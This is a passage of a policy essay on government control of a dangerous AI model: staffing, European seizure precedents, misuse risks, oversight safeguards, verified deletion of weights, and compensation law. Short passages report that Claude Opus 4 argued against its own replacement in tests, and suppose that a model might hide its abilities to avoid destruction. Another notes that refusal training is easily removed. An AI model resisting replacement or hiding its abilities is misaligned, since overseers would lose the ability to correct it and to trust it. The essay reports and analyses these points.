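People are the hardest item on this list to keep. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans involuntary servitude, stops the government from forcing anyone to keep working. Officials have more power over a strike than over an engineer who resigns and joins a rival. President Truman seized the country's soft-coal mines in 1946, and when the miners walked out that November, a court fined their union $3.5 million. The Supreme Court later cut the fine to $700,000 on condition that the union obeyed.

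AI researchers have shown that they can act together quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to leave for Microsoft, and the board soon reinstated him. Most staff at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stayed when the government took control in 2008, but other jobs were scarce then, whereas a good AI engineer might get another offer the same day. Much of the pay at AI companies also comes in shares, so a takeover that wiped out the shares would remove a large part of the reason to stay.

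The Cairo Review applies this argument to China, whose government can coerce its AI companies far more easily than Washington can. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Falling behind matters less if the government only wants to keep old models running. It could concentrate on keeping the staff who operate the servers and respond to misuse, and let go many of the researchers who develop new models, though they would take their knowledge with them.

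Running the old models might cost only about $2 billion a year, assuming they need 60,000 chips at $2 an hour each (about $1 billion) and 500 essential employees at $2 million each (another $1 billion). The hypothetical developer's $20 billion of cash would cover that for nearly ten years. But the developer has also promised to buy $80 billion of computing power. If those payments fall due evenly over five years and include the 60,000 chips, the developer would have to pay $17 billion a year, including salaries, and without revenue its cash would run out in about 14 months.

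Whoever runs the company would therefore need something like a bank receiver's power to drop burdensome contracts. They would have to use it carefully, because a cloud company that lost a lucrative contract might also supply the chips that keep the service online.

### Four forms of control

| Form of control | Who makes the daily decisions | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the existing managers | The developer's managers, under government orders | Staff and suppliers deal with people they know | Managers can stall or obey badly |
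| Appoint an administrator | An outsider with the powers of the board | Can overrule or dismiss managers | Key staff may leave |
| Contract a rival | Another developer or a cloud company | Already has chips and engineers | Gains copies of the weights and the developer's secrets |
| Run the model inside an agency | Government staff | Fewest outsiders have access | Little experience of serving customers, and a motive to use the model |

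European governments have recently used orders and administrators to control three industrial companies. None had a dangerous product, so the cases are most useful for studying what happened to staff, suppliers and money after officials took charge.

### British Steel: orders backed by force

In March 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day and planned to close the company's two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the UK. A furnace that cools is costly and difficult to restart. On 28 March officials advised ministers not to stop the closure, and ministers had no legal power to stop it. Three days later the government learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled or diverted, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). Parliament met on Saturday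 12 April and passed an emergency law the same day.

The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister give a steel company and its directors written directions, including to hire people, make payments or appoint officers. If they disobey or might disobey, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep the specified assets in use. The minister can then also enter the site by force and require anyone there to give reasonable help. Refusing without a good excuse carries up to two years in prison. The minister can give directions only to keep the assets in continued and safe use, so a similar law for AI would need a different purpose clause to allow a minister to stop a training run.

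Officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY reached the site that evening. They shut Jingye's representatives out of the premises and the company's accounts, and British Steel announced an interim chief executive two days later. By 25 April the stock of iron ore pellets was one day away from the minimum, but a ship arrived on 30 April and the furnaces kept running.

The government first controlled the company through its managers, but the arrangement soon became closer to an administration, with new leadership and officials on site. The government identified 203 critical jobs to fill. Its steel team, which had 20 staff before the intervention, needed about 32 for the new programme, plus lawyers, analysts and finance staff from elsewhere. The National Audit Office found that production still missed its weekly target almost every week up to January 2026.

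The government also had no set budget. By the end of January it had spent £377 million, or about £1.3 million a day, and the auditors concluded that it had intervened without a clear exit strategy. By July the cost had reached £555 million, according to Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership*. After failing to agree a sale with Jingye, the government nationalised the company on 16 July 2026, 15 months after taking control (Fortune, 2026).

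The intervention kept the furnaces running partly because the Scunthorpe steelworkers had good reason to cooperate, since they faced losing their jobs if it failed. Some who had left came back. An AI developer's engineers would have much less to fear from walking out, and threatening unhelpful staff with prison would probably lead more of them to resign before officials arrived.

### Gazprom Germania: a trustee without the gas

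Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state-controlled gas company, traded gas and owned Germany's largest gas storage site. At the start of April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it had given up the business. It was unclear who owned the company now, and the new owner wanted to liquidate it. On 4 April the German economy ministry used the Foreign Trade and Payments Act to make the federal energy regulator the company's trustee. The regulator took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss managers, while most of the staff carried on trading gas.

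The trustee controlled the company but not its main supplier. In May 2022 Russia banned dealings with Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, so the company had to replace the missing gas at very high market prices. The German government lent the company billions of euros through a state bank, renamed the company Securing Energy for Europe, and took full ownership that November under a separate energy security law. By then the planned loan had grown to €13.8 billion.

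An administrator at an AI developer would face a similar risk if a major supplier withdrew. The danger would be smaller than it was in Germany because most suppliers would be American companies that a court could order to honour their contracts. Officials would have less power over a chip factory in Taiwan or a data centre in the Gulf.

### Nexperia: half a company

Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that car factories use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, worried that Nexperia's assets and know-how were leaving Europe, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952. His order allowed him to block or reverse the company's decisions but left production alone. Within about a week, at the request of Nexperia's own executives, a specialist court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang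 Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech. The court also appointed a director with a deciding vote and put nearly all the shares under an administrator.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers soon ran short of parts. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

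Meanwhile the company had begun to split. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) to Dongguan. The Chinese side found other suppliers and started mass production on larger wafers in less than 11 months, its top executive told Chinese state media, according to Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). The court-appointed officials now say Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

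Both sides have gone to court in their own countries. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines that Wingtech says could reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The officials are asking investors about taking a stake in the company but deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech.

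The Dutch intervention protected the part of Nexperia that Dutch courts could reach and lost much of the rest. If the US government seized a developer, it could lose an overseas office or data centre in the same way, particularly if the host government objected. Nexperia's Chinese side needed months to replace its wafers, but an overseas team with a copy of the model weights and enough chips could keep running the model without interruption. Officials would have to secure foreign and domestic copies at the same time, which would require help from the host governments.

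### A rival or an agency

A rival developer could probably run the old models better than any administrator with a depleted staff. But it would see its competitor's code and customers, and it would have an interest in letting the service decline. A cloud company may be a better contractor. Amazon and Google already offer Anthropic's models through their clouds, so they have systems that run the models and many of the customers. They also invest in AI developers and build their own models, so they would need strict limits on what they could copy or learn.

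An agency would struggle to run a commercial service, because most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000 a year and agencies have little experience serving thousands of business customers. An agency laboratory is much better suited to studying a single dangerous model, which requires few people, few chips and no customers.

It therefore makes sense to split the work. An administrator could run the company and its older models with the existing staff, and could persuade as many as possible to stay by offering retention pay and promising clearly that the takeover concerned only one model. The Energy Department's laboratories could hold the seized model and let approved testers study it. If too many staff left, a cloud company could run the older models under contract. The plan works only if officials can separate the dangerous model from the older ones, which would be hard if a little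 more training could give the older ones the same dangerous ability.

### The temptation to use the model

A government that seizes a model because it can break into power grids could also use it to break into an enemy's. Military officers would point out that a rival state might soon have the same ability. Their argument would be strongest in a crisis, when there would be the least time to examine it.

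Surveillance is a less visible danger. Intelligence agencies can collect far more messages than analysts can read, and a capable model could read all of them, summarise each person's views and pick out people for attention. The same model could search for embarrassing material about an opposition candidate, choose which critics to audit or write thousands of messages aimed at individual voters. Officials have abused surveillance before, but they needed many people to help them, some of whom refused or talked to reporters. A model can do much of that work, so officials would need only a handful of people.

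The developer's restrictions would not last long in government hands. Whoever runs the model can switch off the filters on users' requests. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but researchers have repeatedly removed this behaviour from openly available models with a little further training. Anyone with the weights and some skill could do the same.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows that governments do want these limits gone. The company had put its Claude models into classified systems but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Cairo Review describes this as a conflict over who draws the line between lawful and safe use. The Pentagon's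 objection was reasonable, since voters do not elect AI executives. But the dispute became public because the company could refuse. If the government had held the weights, officials could have settled the matter without telling anyone.

### What could hold officials back

Congress could ban every use of a seized model except those it lists, such as safety research and finding flaws so that software makers can fix them. Using a model capable of disabling power grids to attack a foreign network would then be a crime unless Congress changed the law. A total ban would be easier to enforce, but it would prevent defenders from learning what the model can do. The research exception needs careful wording because an intelligence agency could describe an attack tool as a test.

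Splitting authority would make a ban harder to evade, which is another reason to spread the key shares beyond the executive branch. Dividing the decision itself has a precedent. When a US agency finds a software flaw its maker doesn't know about, an interagency board weighs whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. But the board's members all come from the executive branch, so a President who wanted a particular answer could pressure every one of them.

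Logs would record who ran the model, what they asked and what it answered. An inspector outside the agency should hold them, since officials who misuse a model will not want to preserve the evidence. The logs would cover only the approved machines, so they would not record the use of a private copy. This safeguard therefore depends on the vault's physical and digital security to prevent copying.

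A court could approve each proposed use of the models in advance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews national security wiretaps in secret, has a mixed record. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Its presiding judge replied to critics in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially during review. But the judges normally hear only from the government, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor one former campaign adviser. A court for seized models should therefore always hear from a security-cleared lawyer whose job is to argue against the proposed use.

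Congress would at least learn from regular reports that the government was using a model. In the British Steel case, the government promised to update Parliament every four working weeks, but The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* objects that ministers' use of the new powers still escapes parliamentary scrutiny. Reports are more useful when legislators can act on them, for example by refusing to renew funding to run the model.

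I expect none of these safeguards would stop a determined President with a compliant Congress. Together, they would make misuse require the cooperation of several institutions and leave a record, which is probably as much as a statute can do.

### Who should own AI companies?

Much of the 2026 debate about government control has been about public ownership of AI companies and has had little to do with dangerous models. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in large AI companies. President Trump said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Trump spoke of a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". White House officials had reportedly discussed with Altman the possibility of OpenAI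 donating shares to the government. OpenAI had also proposed a public wealth fund that could pay its returns to American households.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, like the think tank New Consensus, want the government to take over AI developers that run into financial trouble, when the price would be lower and the owners would have less to defend.

Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees full and partial government ownership as versions of the same mistake, because in both cases officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He argues that people discover what works through competition. He prefers to address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

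Thierer's argument is strong against the government running the industry. It is weaker against temporary custody of one dangerous model, because a tax cannot protect model weights from theft and competition will not make a model that can break a power grid safe. British Steel still gives him some support, because the government first intervened over two furnaces and ended up owning the company.

Public stakes could also make officials slower to act on danger. Suppose the government owned half of the $400 billion developer, and taking custody of its newest model halved the company's value. The public would lose $100 billion on its shares, and households that had come to expect a dividend would notice. A regulator considering a halt order would then have to explain the potential loss to both the Treasury and the developer. Non-voting shares held by an independent fund would reduce this conflict,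 but the fund would still lose money whenever a halt order or custody lowered the developer's value.

### Control without a seizure

A government may not need to own or seize anything. As The Cairo Review argues, its control can grow through contracts and access rules while the companies stay private. The Review names four developments that could push Washington further:

- a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold;
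- a major training run that officials learn about too late;
- armed forces that come to depend on the models;
- a Chinese breakthrough.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Review interprets this as contingency planning.

Access rules have changed fastest. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that, by July 2026, the government was deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most restricted models. Until then, the developers had made those decisions themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A company that needs export licences, federal contracts and electricity permits might find it hard to refuse a government request, even if compliance is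 officially voluntary.

This kind of control avoids most of the problems seen at British Steel and Nexperia. The developer keeps its staff, pays its own bills and continues to improve its models, while officials get the access they want. If a government mainly wants to use a model, a contract is a much better tool than a seizure.

An informal understanding between a company and the White House is also harder to supervise than a seizure, because it may not produce an order that the owner can challenge and reporters can read. A law that restricted only seized models would leave officials free to get the same military or surveillance uses by contract, so Congress would need to require the logs, court approval and reports for those uses, whoever holds the weights.

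## Destroying weights and proving it

Officials who decide that nobody should ever run the power-grid model could wipe the copy in their vault in an afternoon. They would then have to show that it was the last one. Technicians can reliably delete a copy if they know where it is, but no technical method can show that no others exist.

### What destruction has to reach

| What has to go | Where it is | Main difficulty |
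|---|---|---|
| Final weights and checkpoints | The training data centre's disks | There may be hundreds of files in several versions |
| Backups | Commercial clouds and archive tapes | Automatic jobs create copies that few people know about |
| Copies on serving machines | Chip memory and local drives, perhaps in several countries | Every running copy of the model needs the weights |
| Partners' copies | Cloud companies, outside testers and agencies | Partners may have made their own backups |
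| Smaller models trained on the model's outputs | The developer's servers, or a rival's | They are different files and may have different owners |
| Training data and code | The developer's servers and its staff's heads | Harmless models depend on them too |

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, because the small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities and costs less to run. A search for the original files would miss the small model. It could also miss a compressed copy of the original. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes would shrink the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example to 500 gigabytes, probably with some loss of quality.

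Destroying the weights, even along with the training data and code, would delay the next dangerous model but not prevent it. If the data and code survive, the developer can train a similar model again. At the chip price assumed earlier, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips costs $432 million. Barnett cites estimates of how quickly training methods improve, which imply that reaching the same ability a year later would cost between $7 million and $144 million. Officials could order the developer to destroy the data and code as well, but that would cripple its work on harmless models, and the engineers would still remember much of what they did. A narrower order might cover only the practice tasks that taught the model to attack control systems.

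### Deleting the known copies

Deleting a file usually just marks its space on the disk as free, and the contents stay there until something overwrites them. Solid-state drives also keep spare storage that ordinary overwriting can miss. To remove the data, technicians can use the drive's built-in erase command or shred the drive. Copies in the chips' working memory disappear soon after the power goes off, but servers often keep the weights on local drives too.

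Encrypted weights are easier to destroy, because destroying every copy of the key makes them unreadable. If officials have divided the key among themselves, all of them should destroy their shares, so that if one or two secretly keep theirs, they still can't decrypt the weights. Officials should shred the drives anyway, in case someone later breaks the encryption.

They also need to confirm that they are destroying the right model, which they can do with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a protected area of a chip could calculate the hash and confirm that the model someone tested is the one that came out of training. The paper estimated that this was one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. A matching hash would stop a developer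 from handing over a decoy, but it would not rule out other copies. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a search for matching files would miss a slightly altered copy.

### Why verified deletion is unsolved

Barnett's argument is about a government trying to convince other governments that a dangerous model is gone. It has five steps:

1. Anyone with access can copy a model's weights and code, as with other software.
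2. Training itself puts copies on many chips and saves numerous checkpoints, so there is never just one original to destroy.
3. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would not settle the matter, because someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use.
4. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider, and it may want to keep the model.
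5. Other states might therefore have no way to confirm the deletion, even if every copy really was gone.

Barnett concludes that creating such a model should at least lead to continued surveillance for leaks and monitoring of what the developer runs on its chips. Even these measures would fail if someone had already taken a copy.

The first two steps apply to any developer, but a cooperative company can do a lot about them by listing its copies, opening its storage records and letting inspectors watch the deletion. The third step matters less if officials trust the staff who had access to the machines. The fourth applies only if the developer wants to cheat. A company that wants the model gone still has to worry about an employee or a spy, but it can help officials look for them.

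The difference shows up in what a failed search is worth. Let $p$ be the chance that a hidden copy exists before the search, and $d$ the chance that the search would find it. If officials find nothing, the chance that a copy remains is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a cooperative company has a stray copy, and that their search would find it 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. Now suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a rival state has kept a copy, and that inspectors would find it only 10% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls only to about 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why an inspection that satisfies a government at home may give it almost no assurance about a rival state.

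A government that destroys model weights should bring in outside witnesses before it starts, so that it can prove the destruction later. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed banned weapons it had hidden from United Nations inspectors, and kept too few records to prove it. Doubts about those weapons became part of the case for the 2003 invasion, after which American investigators found no stockpiles.

### The FTC's orders to delete algorithms

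The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has made several companies delete AI models built with improperly obtained data. These orders are the closest American precedent for compulsory deletion of weights.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days from the 2021 final order to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. The company had to confirm the destruction in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that a court or agency needed as evidence if it described what it was keeping and why. Once that need ended, it had 30 days to confirm that it had deleted this material too.

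The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records, and interview staff who agreed to talk. It also promised to publish the company's compliance report after a privacy group requested it, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, addressed its compliance with the deletion requirements in one sentence of the report, confirming that it had submitted the statements on time. The public version omits the deletion method and the number of copies. The company had said that it deleted the data and algorithms before the FTC finalised the order, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

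In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled charges that their weight-loss app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The FTC said they paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. They again had 90 days to do so and had to provide a sworn statement, according to the law firm newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022). A legal commentary on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms the settlement covered, or whether any existed.

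The FTC's December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid went further by also covering copies held by other companies. The pharmacy chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, tell third parties to do the same, and provide a yearly certification from its chief executive. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its photos and videos and 60 days to identify and instruct the companies that had received them, according to The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance*.

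Such a deletion can come more than a decade after a company obtains the data. In 2014, the face recognition company Clarifai received about three million users' photos from the dating site OkCupid. On 7 April 2026 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Nine days later it told Representative Trahan's office that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties, as PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports.

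The FTC did not publish the size of any of these models. Face recognition networks of the period commonly had tens of millions of weights. A network with 65 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 260 megabytes. The trillion-parameter model's file is nearly 8,000 times larger. A small file is easier to hide, but foreign intelligence services were unlikely to want Kurbo's algorithms. Companies also train small models on far fewer machines, which leaves fewer copies to find.

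The FTC could rely on sworn statements because it mainly wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, so a forgotten backup that nobody used would do little harm. With the power-grid model, a single forgotten backup could defeat the purpose of the order. Sworn statements would still help, since an employee who might otherwise keep quiet about a copy may be unwilling to commit perjury. Officials would need statements from everyone who had access to the files, and would also have to conduct searches.

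The FTC may be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view these deletions as "the more extreme measures".

### Reasons to keep the weights

If officials have misjudged the model, they can return sealed weights but not destroyed ones. The developer could train a replacement, but it would not be exactly the same model. Destruction would also give the developer a stronger claim to compensation.

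A court may need to examine the model to decide whether officials were right. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Destroying the weights in the first week would leave the judges with only test records. The bill avoids this by requiring the company to preserve the weights, but it sets no end date for that duty.

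Researchers could use the weights to find out how the model learned to attack power grids and which warning signs the developer missed. Grid operators could use its attacks to find the weaknesses they need to fix. This work becomes more urgent if someone may have stolen a copy, because destroying the government's copy could leave defenders without a model that attackers have.

Some developers have promised to keep their models for other reasons. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants researchers to be able to study old models, and it recognises that some users are attached to them. More speculatively, it thinks models might have interests that matter morally.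 In January 2026 the company retired Claude Opus 3 but kept it available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise similar access for every model.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason for preserving weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when testers left it no other way to object. If that behaviour carried over to real situations, a policy of destroying dangerous models might lead a model to hide what it can do. Sealed storage might reduce that risk, though there is little evidence on how models would respond to either policy.

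The promise would probably not cover the power-grid model, because the developer never finished or released it. A company's promise also cannot override a lawful order to destroy a model. The promise depends on the company's survival too, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes. For a dangerous model, that successor would need security as good as the government's.

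### Reasons to destroy them

The risk of theft adds up over time. If spies have a 2% chance of stealing the sealed weights each year, they have about an 18% chance over ten years. The harm from a theft should fall as grid operators fix their systems, but the model may have other abilities that nobody thought to test for. Destruction also removes the temptation for a later government to open the vault, while laws and divided keys can only make the vault harder to open.

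The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but one American and one Russian laboratory kept samples of the virus. The organisation's member states have argued for decades over whether to destroy them and have repeatedly postponed doing so, partly because researchers wanted the virus for work on drugs and vaccines. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room in Maryland, and at least two contained live virus. Canadian researchers later built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. Destroying the official samples would have prevented neither event, which weakens the case for destruction. But it would have removed two places from which someone could steal the virus.

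The best way to handle model weights probably changes over time. Officials could delete all but one of the known copies within days, since extra copies add to the risk of theft and do little for research or an appeal. They could keep the last copy sealed until the courts have ruled and the approved testers have finished. After that, they should have to destroy it by a fixed date unless they give new written reasons for keeping it, such as evidence that a stolen copy is in use. Without a deadline, nobody would have to decide, and the weights could stay in the vault for as long as Fannie Mae has been in conservatorship.

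## Compensation, court review and the end of government control

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. An owner who wants payment normally sues in the Court of Federal Claims, often years later. If a statute authorised the seizure, officials could take the power-grid model first and argue about the price afterwards. Without a statute, a judge might stop them. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel seizure case, the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure, or that anyone could measure the harm to a working business.

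The owner must also show that model weights are property. Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that weights are usually protected only as trade secrets, because copyright requires a human author and a training process produces the weights. AI companies have already begun to use trade secret law against regulators. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without payment. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any secrets, and xAI appealed.

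### When the government would have to pay

The government would most clearly owe money if it ran an entire AI company. In May 1943 it took over most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. It flew the American flag at every mine, put up signs reading "United States Property!" and made the managers its agents. In 1951 all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government's control of the Pewee Coal Company's mine was a taking, although it had lasted less than six months.

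The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 during the takeover, and a lower court had awarded it $2,241.26, mainly for a wage rise the government had imposed. Four justices thought a government that runs a business should keep the profits and bear the losses. Justice Reed thought it should pay only for losses it had caused, and four dissenters would have awarded nothing. The hypothetical AI developer would spend $17 billion a year with no revenue, and a government running it would bear that loss under the four justices' rule. Reed's rule might require the government to pay about as much if the company had been profitable until the takeover.

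Custody of the files alone may also be a taking under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A programme to stabilise raisin prices required growers to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one season. The Horne family refused, and the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land. Growers sometimes had to surrender raisins that stayed in a private warehouse, so the government might still have to pay if it sealed weights on the developer's own servers.

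Officials could instead copy the weights and leave the developer its own copy. The best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides, which had taken more than $23.6 million to produce. The Court held that trade secrets are property and that their value lies in keeping competitors from using them. A government would destroy that value if it gave the weights to a rival, but would do much less harm if it kept a copy that nobody opened.

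Monsanto's claim also depended on when it had submitted its data. The company could seek payment for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed secrecy, but not for data submitted later under a law that allowed disclosure. Congress could similarly require developers to accept possible government custody of their model weights as a condition of a licence to train frontier models. Developers that accepted the licence would find it harder to argue that they had not expected custody.

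*Horne* limits this approach. The government argued that growers had accepted the rules by choosing to sell raisins, but the Court held that selling a crop is not a special government benefit, unlike a licence to sell hazardous chemicals: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that can break into power grids is closer to the pesticide, but the developer would have to hand over the model itself, whereas Monsanto had to hand over only information about its product.

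A halt order seizes no property, so courts would treat it as regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe. The majority held that a temporary ban does not automatically require compensation, and that courts should weigh its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The majority worried that paying for every delay would push officials into hasty decisions.

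A 45-day halt that wastes $216 million of chip time costs the hypothetical $400 billion developer about 0.05% of its value, so the developer would have a weak claim for compensation. A longer halt is harder to defend. The majority reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends. A model may be obsolete by the time a halt ends. The majority also saw less risk of singling out individual owners in a ban covering a whole area, but a halt order might cover only one company. It suggested that bans lasting over a year might deserve special scepticism, but did not consider whether a series of short bans should count as one long one. That question would arise under the FRONTIER Act, because its 90-day orders are renewable.

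### The exception for public dangers

Governments have sometimes destroyed dangerous property without paying for it. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army demolished oil companies' terminals to keep them out of enemy hands. It later paid for the fuel and vehicles but not the terminals, and the Supreme Court upheld that refusal in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). The terminals were harmless in the companies' hands, but the enemy could have used them. Model weights might similarly be harmless in a careful developer's hands but dangerous in someone else's.

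Musser notes that emergencies and public health can justify government action without compensation, but courts have not settled how far these exceptions apply to AI. The developer would argue that nobody was about to capture its data centre and that better security would have been enough. Officials would need evidence of an immediate danger that milder measures could not address.

Whether the government owes compensation may also depend on what it does with the weights after taking them. Merrill's *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"* argues that courts should focus more on those words in the Constitution and rely less on historical exceptions. Under that approach, the government would have a weaker case for refusing compensation if it used the model to search foreign networks than if it destroyed it.

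| Measure | Closest case | Would the government owe money? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt of a few months | *Tahoe-Sierra* | Probably not |
| Halt renewed for more than a year | *Tahoe-Sierra* | Possibly, especially if it covers one developer |
| Sealing the weights | *Horne* | Probably, unless the danger exception applies |
| Using the weights or giving them to a rival | *Monsanto* and *Horne* | Very likely |
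| Running the company | *Pewee Coal* | Yes, though the amount is uncertain |
| Destroying the weights | *Caltex* | Perhaps not, if the danger was immediate |

### What a dangerous model is worth

Courts normally award the property's market value at the time the government took it. No one openly sells frontier weights, so lawyers would argue about how else to value them. Suppose the power-grid model has cost $432 million to train so far (90 days at $4.8 million a day), and the developer expects it to earn $2 billion after running costs ($500 million a month for four months) before a rival overtakes it.

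| Way of valuing the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chip time spent on training | $432 million |
| Expected profit if the developer could sell it freely | $2 billion |
| The same profit with a 75% chance of a lawful ban on release | $500 million |
| Value if nobody could lawfully use it | Close to zero |
| Half the company's market value | $200 billion |

Training cost is easy to check but is a poor measure of value, because an expensive run can produce a worthless model and a successful one can earn far more than it cost. Expected profit is closer to what a buyer would pay. A buyer would also discount for the chance of a ban, which is why the third estimate is a quarter of the second.

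The government would argue for a value near zero on the grounds that no one could safely release the model. That argument is stronger if a general safety law already banned such models. If only the seizure order prevented release, officials would be using the seizure itself to lower the property's price. The developer could also argue that it would have removed the dangerous ability and sold the model without it. A court is unlikely to count what foreign spies might offer, even if it exceeds any lawful bid, because the sale would be illegal.

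The $200 billion figure measures the harm to shareholders, which is not necessarily the value of what the government took. Courts usually exclude an owner's indirect losses, but they have been more generous when the government takes over a whole business. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army took over an Omaha laundry during World War II, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could seek payment for lost customers as well as for the plant. Taking one model rather than the whole company could therefore save the government a great deal of money.

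The gap would be larger for a real developer. Anthropic's expected valuation is at least $1.8 trillion. A $2 billion award would be about 0.1% of that, but halving the company's value would cost shareholders at least $900 billion. Buying half the shares, the size of the stake Senator Sanders proposed for the government, would cost about as much. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that it would be unconstitutional to take the shares without payment, and the Cato Institute (2026) adds that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem.

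Congress could make the amount of compensation more predictable by sending disputes to an arbitrator first. The Supreme Court accepted such a system in *Monsanto*, and Musser thinks it would make courts less likely to strike down a whole statute or reopen each valuation. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no compensation clause, so a developer would have to rely on the ordinary right to sue.

### What the AIG shareholders' suit tests

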